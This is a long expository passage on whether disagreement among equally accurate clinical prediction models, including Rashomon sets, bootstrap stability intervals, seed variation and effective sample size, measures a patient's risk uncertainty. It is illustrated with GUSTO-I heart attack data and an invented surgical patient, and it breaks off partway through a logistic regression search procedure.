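# Disagreement Among Equally Accurate Models as a Measure of Uncertainty in Clinical Prediction

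## What disagreement among equally accurate models is taken to measure

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or scan findings, to estimate the probability that they have a disease now or will suffer some event within a stated time. Doctors use these models to help decide who needs a biopsy, a statin or closer monitoring. Researchers publish thousands of new models every year, and most give a single number without indicating how uncertain it is, as Riley, Collins and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025).

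For many outcomes, several models perform about equally well but estimate quite different risks for the same patient. Some researchers propose collecting these models and reporting how far apart their estimates for a patient are, as a measure of how uncertain that patient's risk is.

Five equally accurate models might estimate a hypothetical patient's risk of a serious complication after surgery as 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.12. The lowest estimate is one in twenty and the highest is almost one in four, and the usual reports on accuracy give the surgeon no reason to prefer either.

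### Risks, performance and thresholds

The output of a clinical model is a statement about a group of patients. CRASH, a web tool for traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months. This means that about 59 of 100 patients with the same predictor values would have that outcome.

Researchers judge models mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with an estimated risk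 of 10% have the outcome. Halving every risk a model produces would ruin its calibration but leave its ranking of patients, and therefore its AUC, unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds clinical utility, meaning whether decisions made with the model are better on average, and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. All of these measures are averages over many patients, so two models can score equally on every one and still give the same patient different risks.

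A treatment threshold is the risk at or above which the clinician acts. Choosing it means weighing the consequences of an unneeded intervention against those of a missed outcome. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which clinicians first look at how many alerts each of several thresholds would produce. With a threshold of 0.10, three of the five models put the invented patient in the treatment group and two do not.

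### The candidate set

Breiman (2001) called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a linear regression in which an analyst wants the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. These equations use different variables, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was mostly concerned with explanation, whereas the proposal here concerns how the same effect changes individual predictions.

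The formal version needs a class of models $F$, a loss $L(f)$ that measures how badly a model $f$ predicts, and a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$. If $f^*$ is the model in the class with the lowest loss, then the candidate set, or Rashomon set, is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}.$$

If the best model has a loss of 0.200 and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.010, every model with a loss up to 0.210 belongs to the set. A larger tolerance can only add models, so the amount of disagreement found depends partly on the choice of $\varepsilon$. Some researchers instead score models on several objectives and keep the Pareto front, which contains the models that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

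Listing the whole set is rarely possible, although an algorithm called TreeFarms can enumerate every near-best decision tree when the trees have few branches. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) build on it in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*. For neural networks, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish the true set from an empirical one, which contains only models that somebody actually trained. Models in the empirical set are compared with the best model in the pool, which may perform much worse than the best in the class. Estimates from small pools also vary more. When Apicella and colleagues estimated what fraction of trained models fell inside the tolerance, the median standard deviation of the estimate was 0.097 with pools of ten models and 0.032 with pools of 100. The five models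 in the invented case are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for a reliable estimate.

### How far apart the models are

There are several ways to put a number on the spread, and they do not always move together.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Lowest and highest risk | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Standard deviation | Root of the average squared distance from the mean | 0.062 |
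| Dissenting models | Smaller group when the threshold divides the set | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Disagreeing pairs | Pairs of models on opposite sides of the threshold | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The squared distances from the mean of 0.12 are 0.0049, 0.0016, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0121. Their average is 0.0039, and the square root of that average is about 0.062. The model at 0.23 accounts for more than half of the sum of the squared distances.

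With hundreds or thousands of models, the highest and lowest risks predicted for a patient depend on a few outlying models. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a 95% range, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's predicted risks. It defines "decision uncertainty" as the share of models that lead to the less common decision for that patient. This share ranges from 0, when all models lead to the same decision, to 0.5. Other measures describe a group of patients. Ambiguity, for example, is the fraction of patients for whom at least two models in the set lead to different decisions.

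Adding a model to the set can reduce the standard deviation but never the range. Suppose a researcher adds two models to the five, both slight variants of the model that gave the patient 0.10, and both also give 0.10. The range is unchanged, but the standard deviation falls from 0.062 to 0.053 and the share of dissenting models from 40% to 29%, even though the new models add no information about the patient. Nguyen and colleagues encountered this problem with decision trees, where many differently drawn trees divide patients in the same way, and kept one tree from each group of duplicates.

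Decision disagreement can misrepresent how much models differ. Hsu and Calmon (2022) note in *Rashomon Capacity* that counting classifications can overstate the difference, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite classifications at a cut-off of 0.5. Counting can also understate it. At a threshold of 0.25, all five models agree not to treat the invented patient, although their risk estimates still differ fivefold. One model's estimate is exactly 0.10, so changing the rule from treating at or above 0.10 to treating only above it would reverse the majority decision but leave the count at two dissenters out of five. Hsu and Calmon's alternative uses the scores themselves and ranges from 1, when all models give the same score, to the number of possible classes, here 2. For the invented patient it is about 1.04, which indicates almost no disagreement, even though the choice of model determines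 whether the patient is treated at the 0.10 threshold.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose all five models gave the patient a risk of 0.12, and that this was exactly right. The surgeon still could not know whether the complication would occur. This remaining uncertainty is called irreducible, or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether 0.12 is the correct risk, and better data or models could reduce it.

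Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, give a way to separate the two for outcomes that either happen or do not. Let $Y$ be 1 if the complication occurs and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the risk from a model picked at random out of the set. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome, which is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 for a mean risk of 0.12. The first term on the right is the irreducible uncertainty averaged over the models. The five values of $p(1-p)$ are 0.0475, 0.0736, 0.0900, 0.1204 and 0.1771, and their average is 0.1017. The second term is the disagreement, 0.0039, which is the square of the standard deviation calculated earlier. The two terms add up to 0.1056. The same formula also appears in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*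 (2026).

So disagreement makes up less than 4% of the total, but it can still matter a great deal to a decision, because the risks run from 0.05 to 0.23 and fall on both sides of the threshold. Chance makes up the rest because a yes-or-no outcome is very noisy unless its risk is close to 0 or 1. The total depends only on the mean, so if all five models had returned 0.12, it would still be 0.1056, all of it in the first term. Disagreement therefore doesn't add to the uncertainty about the outcome, but attributes some of it to ignorance instead of chance. The chance term is also calculated from the models' own predictions, so if all five share an error, their agreement still makes the ignorance term small.

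The phrase "picked at random" also assumes a probability distribution. Sale and colleagues take a distribution over possible risks as given, but a candidate set does not come with one. Weighting the five models equally is therefore a choice, and the duplicates above show that it affects the result.

Before anyone proposed candidate sets, statisticians had two established ways to produce a distribution of risks for a patient. For a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws many samples with replacement from the original data, repeats the model-building procedure on each, and takes the middle 95% of the risks the refitted models predict for the patient. A Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over a model's parameters after combining prior assumptions with the data. Each set of parameters implies a risk for the patient, so the posterior also gives a distribution of risks, from which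 the analyst can read an interval. Either method can change a decision near a threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, but the mean of his bootstrap distribution is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts. Estimation uncertainty comes from having a finite training sample. Another 400 patients from the same population would have produced somewhat different coefficients. Model uncertainty comes from choices such as whether to use regression or a random forest, which variables to include, how to code them, and how to tune the model. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the setting where a model was built and the one where it is used. Laboratories measure the same biomarker with different kits,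 hospitals record different things as missing, and patient populations change over time. Standard intervals cover only estimation uncertainty, because they assume that the modelling, data and population decisions are fixed. Terminology varies between papers, which can mislead readers. Riley and colleagues, for example, use "model uncertainty" for uncertainty in a fitted model's parameters, which Barreñada and colleagues call estimation uncertainty.

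The invented patient's five risks could have come from five bootstrap refits of one regression, five types of algorithm trained on one dataset, or one algorithm trained in five hospitals. The risks, their mean and their standard deviation would be the same in all three cases.

### The risk that nobody observes

We cannot test whether a spread of 0.05 to 0.23 is too wide or too narrow by comparing it with the patient's true risk, and a lack of data is only part of the reason.

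*On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the running example of a man called Sam and his risk of dying in the next 12 months. The obvious way to estimate this risk is to count how many people who share some of Sam's characteristics died, but the result depends on which characteristics one picks. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) works through the same difficulty with a woman named Alice, who could be matched with others on age, sex, blood pressure, weight, job or vaccination history. Each choice generally gives a different rate, and matching on everything leaves a group too small to give a reliable rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in 1866.

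A clinical model's list of predictors defines its reference class. A risk of 0.08 may be correct for patients who share the invented patient's age and type of surgery, and 0.23 may be correct for the smaller group who also share the same kidney function. Both models would then be well calibrated, and they would disagree because they estimate different quantities, not because of ignorance about a single one. Models that use the same predictors do estimate the same quantity.

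*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) gives evidence that this disagreement is large in practice. It describes a 1995 comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict death in intensive care, applied to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average estimates differed by only 1 percentage point. Yet their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points for 19.8% of patients, and by 10 to 20 points for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they shared only three: coma, creatinine and blood oxygen.

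In Stern's example, three of six patients die. A method divides the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. There are nine ways to do this, since any two of the three patients who die can be grouped with any one of the three who survive. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination, but no patient is in the same group every time. Each patient who dies is at high risk under six methods and at low risk under the other three.

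Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people construct probabilities with models and tie them to the world through calibration, and that the reference class problem is then not really a problem. The two views have much the same implications for the use of intervals, because neither holds that a patient has a true individual risk that could be measured.

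Even with a fixed list of predictors, a patient's risk can't be observed, only whether the patient has the complication. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. No one could tell the two worlds apart from a record of rainfall, yet all the uncertainty is irreducible in the first and none of it is in the second. Outcome data can therefore determine the total variance without determining how much of it is irreducible.

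Checking intervals against outcomes instead does not help when outcomes are noisy, as Barber (2020) explains in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* A prediction set for a yes-or-no event can contain "yes", "no" or both. If the invented patient's risk really is 0.12, "no" is right 88% of the time, so a set that must be right 95% of the time has to contain both answers, which makes it uninformative. The useful target is the probability, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check intervals against it directly only in simulations, where they set the true risks. With real patients, they can test calibration, which assesses predictions for groups rather than individuals.

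### The proposal, and what speaks against it

Nguyen and colleagues present the candidate set as a reasonable middle ground between picking one best model and averaging over every possible model. The first ignores doubt about the choice, and the second includes many models that the data have already made implausible. Poor models disagree with good ones because they are poor, so leaving them out makes the remaining disagreement more likely to reflect real ambiguity in the data. Nguyen and colleagues applied this idea to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases a human should label next. Choosing the cases on which near-best trees disagreed improved accuracy by up to 20% across five benchmark datasets. This is decent evidence that the disagreement points to informative cases, but it does not show that a range of 0.05 to 0.23 has the right width. *Rashomon perspective for measuring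 uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) also uses the candidate set to measure uncertainty about when machines will fail.

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of this literature, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish uncertainty from multiplicity, which the proposal brings together. In their account, uncertainty concerns confidence in a prediction and takes in all possible models, each weighted by its probability given the data. Multiplicity is the variation in predictions among good models, those that a developer might plausibly deploy, and it shows how much a prediction depends on the developer's choices. They recommend multiplicity for studying the effect of those choices, and uncertainty for questions about information, including active learning. The distinction is not firm, however, since Nguyen and colleagues applied the candidate set to active learning.

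The review defines multiplicity, by analogy with uncertainty, as the entropy of the average prediction over the good models. By this formula, models that agree can have the same entropy as models that disagree. Five models that all give 0.12 have the same average as the five in the example, and so the same entropy. The review's other formula, the variance of the predictions across the set, does measure disagreement and matches the second term of the split above.

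Roth and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that large disagreement shows the models can still be improved. If two models differ substantially on many patients, their average predictions also differ within some large group, such as all patients to whom the first model gives a probability at least 0.10 higher than the second does. The average outcome in a large group can be measured, and it can match at most one of the two predictions. The analyst corrects the model that failed, which lowers its squared error, and repeats the comparison. After a limited number of rounds, the two models agree on almost everyone. On this view, equally accurate models continue to disagree widely only because researchers restrict themselves to a fixed class of models, such as trees of a certain depth, and the corrected model may lie outside it.

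This is a strong argument against reading widespread disagreement as a limit of knowledge, but it is weaker for an individual patient. Roth and colleagues guarantee agreement on, say, 99% of people. They admit that they can promise nothing about the true risk of someone in the remaining 1%, for whom they suggest more expert time. They also stress that models can agree and still be wrong. Disagreement that remains after such corrections would be a much better candidate for a measure of uncertainty than disagreement that nobody has tried to remove. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* leaves open whether variation across models reflects meaningful uncertainty or instability in the modelling pipeline.

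The correct interpretation of the spread depends on which models the researchers included in the set, what they varied to produce those models, and what they held fixed.

The criterion for including models in the set matters because a performance measure can miss the fault that makes their predictions differ. Selecting models on AUC alone would include the model with every risk halved, and the hypothetical patient's range of predicted risks would widen only because that model is poorly calibrated.

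The source of randomness that researchers vary matters just as much. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 neural networks on five standard non-medical datasets, changing one source at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the units that the training procedure randomly switches off. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best models than varying either of the others, but those models disagreed more. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions will differ.

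Anything the researchers hold fixed across the models adds nothing to the spread of predictions. If all five models learned from one hospital's records, the range from 0.05 to 0.23 does not account for the possibility that patients at another hospital are different.

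## Heart attack deaths predicted by refitting one model many times

GUSTO-I was a trial in the early 1990s that compared four clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Its public dataset covers 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The dataset is large enough to compare a model built from a few hundred of the patients with one built from all of them, which clinical researchers can rarely do.

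In *Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction* (2005), Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues applied five logistic regression models to the whole dataset. Three were older models, and two came from the GUSTO-I data. They sorted the predicted risks into categories and used weighted kappa to measure how well each pair of models agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most pairs scored below 0.6, which they considered low.

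Calling the five models "equally valid" slightly overstates their similarity. The three older models had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78, or 0.78 to 0.79 after the researchers re-estimated their coefficients, while the two GUSTO-I models reached about 0.82. A candidate set limited to models within 0.02 AUC of the best would contain only the GUSTO-I models, which had the advantage of being tested on the data used to develop them. The older models also overestimated risk on average, which may explain some of the disagreement. Changing the intercept corrected this overestimation. The models also used different predictors, so they were partly estimating different quantities. The comparison therefore mixes several causes of disagreement, whereas refitting a single model on different samples isolates the effect of having a finite training sample.

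### The bootstrap procedure

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, ask how much a patient's risk would change if the researchers had happened to recruit a different sample of the same size from the same population and then followed the same steps. A second sample is seldom available, so they imitate one with the bootstrap:

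1. Record the risk that the finished model gives each patient in the original data.
2. Draw a sample with replacement from the original data, with as many patients as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step that led to the original model.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of each patient in the original data.
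5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store the results together, so that each patient has one risk from the original model and at least 200 from the refits.
7. Summarise how much each patient's risks vary.

Step 3 is the most demanding. If the researchers originally dropped weak predictors or tuned the model by cross-validation, each refit has to do the same. Otherwise the refits vary too little and the resulting range is too narrow. Decisions made by eye, such as how to model a curved relationship, are hard to automate, and Riley and Collins accept that some compromise may be necessary.

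For step 7 they report the 95% range of each patient's refitted risks. They also average the absolute differences between the original risk $\hat p_i$ and the $B$ refitted risks $\hat p_{bi}$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i|.$$

Suppose the original model produced the invented surgical patient's risk of 0.10, and refits produced the other four risks, 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.23. The refits would differ from the original by an average of 0.06. Riley and Collins call this average the mean absolute prediction error, although it measures distance from the original model's prediction, not from the true risk.

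When an ordinary logistic regression with seven predictors was refitted using all 40,830 patients in GUSTO-I, its predicted risks hardly changed from one refit to the next, and the average difference across patients was 0.0027. With a random 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 0.03. For one patient in that smaller sample, the original model predicted a risk of 0.5, while the refitted models' predictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

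The modelling method also mattered. In a sample of 752 patients with 53 deaths, the average difference was 0.019 for a regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and can remove predictors entirely. It was 0.047 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at the software's default settings, and patients with an original risk of 0.1 had refitted risks from 0 to 0.5. When Riley and Collins limited the trees to a depth of three, the forest's average difference fell to 0.019. It rose again to 0.045 when they set aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the forest, mainly because fewer patients were left to build it. The patients and their records were the same throughout, so a wide range of refitted risks can result from a software setting as much as from anything unusual about the patient.

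### Steady accuracy, unsteady risks

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used the same procedure to compare how stable a model's accuracy is with how stable its individual predictions are. They fitted a lasso regression with eight predictors to 500 GUSTO-I patients, 35 of whom died. The model's c-statistic was 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of the same kind of model fitted to all 40,830 patients, so a researcher with only the small sample might well have found it promising.

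Across the bootstrap refits, 95% of the c-statistics lay between 0.77 and 0.82. But for a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.2, the refitted models predicted risks from about 0 to about 0.8. In the full dataset, the range for such a patient was 0.15 to 0.25.

One patient's predicted risk can change a lot while the c-statistic barely changes, because the c-statistic is calculated from every pair of one patient who died and one who survived. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, there are 35 × 465 = 16,275 pairs, and each survivor belongs to only 35 of them. If one survivor's predicted risk rose from almost 0 to 0.8 and everyone else's stayed the same, at most 35 pairs would change and the c-statistic would fall by no more than about 0.002. Errors for different patients also partly cancel out.

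The instability can affect treatment. With a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a different refit. In the full dataset, only patients very close to the threshold had much chance of crossing it.

Nobody removed the poor refits, so these models are not a candidate set. Their calibration curves varied widely, and a c-statistic of 0.77 is 0.05 below the original model's, although the original had the advantage of being tested on its own training data. A strict tolerance would discard many of the refits, and the range of 0 to 0.8 would probably shrink. The bootstrap keeps the poor refits because it estimates what would have happened with another 500 patients, and researchers who had only those patients could not have known that their model was a poor one. Filtering by accuracy could therefore make the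 range too narrow as a measure of sampling uncertainty.

### Stability intervals

Riley and Collins call the 95% range a stability interval rather than a confidence interval, because a confidence interval implies that some true value probably lies inside it. They doubt that an individual's true risk can be specified at all, and they point out that no fitted model is true. The stability interval describes how much the predictions from one way of building a model would vary from sample to sample.

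The wording matters because a patient who hears "95% confidence" will reasonably think the real risk is almost certainly inside the range. The seven steps don't support that conclusion without the further assumption that the model has the right form and so gives the right risk on average. The bootstrap does not test this assumption.

A later article by Riley and colleagues (2025) uses "uncertainty interval" more loosely, as a general term that also covers confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals. In their example, a model built from 500 patients estimates a GUSTO-I patient's risk at 0.24, and 10,000 refits give an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. They add that the method of building the model must aim for good calibration, since an interval around poorly calibrated predictions is of little help.

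The sample also has to represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Riley and colleagues warn in the multiverse paper that bootstrap samples from a small and unrepresentative dataset may underestimate the real instability. Resampling GUSTO-I patients also can't capture applicability uncertainty, such as how a model would perform in a different country or with present-day treatment.

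### Changing the data or only the seed

Retraining a neural network on identical data with a different random seed changes its predictions, as resampling patients does. The seed is the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training patients. Seed variation is easy to produce, and deep ensembles usually depend on it, so comparing it with the variation from resampling is useful.

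Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured both. They trained each type of model 100 times, on either 500 or 5,000 patients, and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. In one condition each version had a new training sample, and in the other only the seed changed. They defined a candidate set by its loss on test data, as in the earlier definition, and measured the spread by the 95% range.

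Their first experiment used simulated patients, whose true risks were known. A logistic model with five predictors, two of them pure noise, generated the outcomes. With 500 training patients, the different model types had average losses from 0.520 to 0.536 and accuracies from 72.4% to 73.8%. With 5,000, the losses were between 0.517 and 0.520, so every type would fall within even a small tolerance. The table gives the average width of the 95% range for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

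| Training patients | Model | New data | New seed only | Seed width as share of data width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Logistic regression, deterministic fit | 0.260 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | One-layer network | 0.389 | 0.107 | 28% |
| 500 | Two-layer network | 0.491 | 0.137 | 28% |
| 5,000 | Logistic regression, deterministic fit | 0.081 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | Logistic regression, stochastic fit | 0.114 | 0.105 | 92% |
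| 5,000 | One-layer network | 0.128 | 0.069 | 54% |
| 5,000 | Two-layer network | 0.154 | 0.093 | 60% |

Miller and Blume's figures for 500 patients don't support their conclusion that, for highly flexible networks, seed variation is "comparable in magnitude" to variation from new training data. Changing the seed produced a range of predictions little more than a quarter as wide as changing the data did. The gap was larger for decisions at a threshold of about 0.53, where two versions of the two-layer network disagreed about 39.8% of the time when the data changed and 6.2% when only the seed did.

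The claim is more defensible with 5,000 patients. In every band of true risk, the seed width for both networks was between 54% and 65% of the data width. This share rose because adding patients reduced the data width proportionally more than the seed width. For the two-layer network, the data width fell by about two thirds and the seed width by about one third.

A researcher who trains a network on one small dataset with many seeds and reports the spread as the patient's uncertainty will therefore give a range that is much too narrow. Resampling the data but leaving out seed variation understates the range by less. If the two sources of variation are independent, their squared widths roughly add, and combining them would widen the two-layer network's range from 0.491 to about 0.51 with 500 patients, and from 0.154 to about 0.18 with 5,000. The increase would be smaller if the resampled versions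 already included some seed variation.

Seed width came closest to data width in the logistic regression with a stochastic fit, where it was 92% of the data width and larger than the seed width of either network. Miller and Blume's argument does not predict this. They attribute seed variation to models with far more parameters than training patients, which have many equally good solutions, but this model has only six parameters. A penalised logistic regression has a single best solution. The stochastic method updates the coefficients after each small batch of patients, and probably stopped at slightly different points around that solution. The deterministic method removed this variation completely with almost no change in average loss, so the variation is a poor measure of uncertainty about the patient.

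The second experiment used GUSTO-I, where nobody knows the true risks. Miller and Blume drew training samples from part of the dataset, kept 10,000 patients for testing, and plotted the spread against the predicted risk. They graph and describe the widths but give no percentages, so the percentages above apply only to simulated patients. In GUSTO-I too, neural networks had a wider spread than logistic regression in every condition, although their average performance was similar. The spread was largest for patients at high risk, well above the treatment threshold of about 0.07. Much of the spread therefore didn't change the treatment decision, although a patient might still want to know whether the risk of death is nearer 0.3 or 0.6.

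### A narrow range around the wrong risk

The deterministic logistic regression gave exactly the same risks with all 100 seeds. This shows only that the fitting method is repeatable, because a regression with badly chosen predictors, or with deaths recorded for the wrong patients, would also give identical risks with every seed.

New training data do change a deterministic fit, but they reveal only part of its error. Let $p$ be the actual risk among patients with certain predictor values, and $\hat p$ the model's estimate. Averaged over all the training samples that researchers might have drawn, the squared error is

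$$\mathrm{E}[(\hat p - p)^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\hat p] - p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p).$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which depends on how far the model's average estimate is from the actual risk. The second is the variation in the estimate between samples, and the bootstrap estimates only this term. A rigid model can't change much to fit different data, so its second term is small however large its bias is.

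A model that ignores every predictor would give each GUSTO-I patient the average risk of 0.070. Refitting it changes that risk only as much as the death rate varies between bootstrap samples, so the 95% range in the full dataset would be about 0.067 to 0.072. A frail 85-year-old in shock would get the same narrow range as an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with a small infarct.

This model has a c-statistic of 0.5, so any sensible tolerance would exclude it, but a model with a milder version of the same fault can pass. Suppose that both a very slow and a very fast pulse raise the risk of death, and that a regression allows only a straight-line effect. If few patients have a very slow pulse, the error hardly affects the c-statistic, but every refit will underestimate those patients' risk. More data would narrow the range of their predicted risks around a value that is still too low.

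The narrower ranges of logistic regression in Miller and Blume's simulation are not general evidence in its favour, because a logistic model generated the outcomes and a rigid fit of that form was therefore close to correct. They acknowledge that constrained models may have more bias when the real relationships are nonlinear. They also suggest preferring the more stable model when accuracy is comparable, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes stability as proof that the predicted risks are correct.

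Researchers can also reduce measured instability directly. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples, then trained a final network on the original data with a penalty for differing from the bootstrap networks' predictions. On GUSTO-I, the average distance between the final network's predicted risks and the median of the bootstrap networks' predicted risks was 0.019, compared with 0.059 for a network trained without the penalty. The penalty left the AUC essentially unchanged.

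This is less of an improvement than it appears, because the penalty directly reduces the quantity being measured. The 200 bootstrap networks' predictions for each patient still vary as much as before, and the final network's predictions have only moved closer to the middle of them. Testing whether the final network's predictions would be steadier if it were trained on different patients would require repeating the whole procedure, including the penalty, on many new samples.

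The baseline, the network without the penalty, is also odd because it differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of the GUSTO-I patients. If only sampling variation separated it from the bootstrap networks, the figure should be about 5%, and it was 6% in Matijevic and Yau's simulated data. A systematic difference probably separated them on GUSTO-I, and that difference is included in the distance of 0.059 used to measure instability.

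### Effective sample size

An interval of 0.08 to 0.58 is hard to explain to a patient. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express the same sampling uncertainty as a number of people. If doctors could count deaths among $N$ patients with the same predictor values and a risk of $p$, the variance of the observed death rate would be $p(1-p)/N$. The effective sample size $N^*$ is the number for which this equals the variance of the model's prediction:

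$$N^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}.$$

If the invented surgical patient's five risks came from bootstrap refits, the numerator would be 0.1056 and the denominator 0.0039, which gives about 27. The prediction would be as precise as a complication rate estimated from 27 similar patients.

Thomassen and colleagues built five types of model from the 23,034 GUSTO-I patients treated in the United States, using the same 15 candidate predictors, and tested them on the 17,796 patients treated elsewhere. In the table, XGBoost is a method that builds decision trees one after another, and an elastic net is a close relative of the lasso.

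| Model | c-statistic | Median effective sample size | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 353 | 3 to 2,595 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 to 942 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 to 1,643 |

The c-statistics are almost identical, but the median effective sample sizes differ by a factor of more than 600. For a patient with a risk of 0.07, an effective sample size of 2,532 means the predicted risk has a standard deviation of about 0.005, while an effective sample size of 4 means about 0.13. Even the logistic regression, trained on more than 23,000 people, had an effective sample size of only 12 for at least one patient, which an average over all patients would hide.

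For some patients with extremely low predicted risks, the logistic regression's effective sample size is larger than the whole training sample. This does not require thousands of similar patients, because the model estimates each coefficient from everybody and assumes that the same equation holds throughout. Thomassen and colleagues state that their interpretation assumes the model is correct. This assumption matters because a model that gives everyone the average risk would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient. It bases each prediction on all 23,034 people but ignores the differences between them.

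Which patients count as similar also depends on the model. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a doctor telling a patient that her prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age and with similar other illnesses. The patient asks whether any of them were women. The doctor could not have answered her using their own GUSTO-I models, because the 15 predictors include height and weight but not sex.

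Thomassen and colleagues also tested whether the bootstrap estimates sampling variation correctly, which few studies of individual predictions do. They simulated new outcomes for GUSTO-I patients from a known model, refitted each type of model 100 times, and compared the actual variation in its predictions with the bootstrap's estimate. The ordinary bootstrap was accurate for logistic regression and close for the elastic net. It greatly overestimated the effective sample size for the random forest, so the forest's intervals would be too narrow, and underestimated it for the neural network, whose intervals would be too wide. A parametric bootstrap, which generates new outcomes from the fitted model instead of resampling patients, was more accurate for all five types of model. To save computing time, they kept the tuning settings fixed during these tests, so the results exclude variation from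 retuning.

The five types of model also gave many patients substantially different risks. Unlike the models that Steyerberg and colleagues compared in 2005, they were trained on the same patients and candidate predictors, so differences in the available information cannot explain much of the disagreement. Two models can give the same patient narrow bootstrap intervals that do not overlap.

In the multiverse paper, Riley and colleagues mention that each bootstrap refit could also use a modelling strategy picked at random from several plausible ones, but they consider this usually unnecessary or uninformative. That is fair with 500 patients, where resampling alone can move a patient's predicted risk from almost 0 to 0.8. It is harder to accept with tens of thousands of patients, where resampling can leave a range as narrow as 0.15 to 0.25 and the choice of model may matter more than the choice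 of sample.

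## How the accuracy tolerance sets the range in logistic risk models

Unlike a bootstrap, a candidate set leaves out poorly fitting models, so the range of risks it gives a patient depends on the tolerance. Logistic regression is well suited to studying this dependence because its loss has a single minimum, so analysts can search the whole set, not just the few models they have trained.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) look for the lowest and highest risk that any near-best logistic regression gives each person. They call the interval between these risks the viable prediction range.

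### Refitting the model around one patient

The measure of fit is the average log loss. A patient's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that predicts a risk of 0.10 scores 0.11 if the patient stays well and 2.30 if the patient has the outcome. The search has five steps:

1. Fit an ordinary logistic regression, and record its average loss and each patient's baseline risk.
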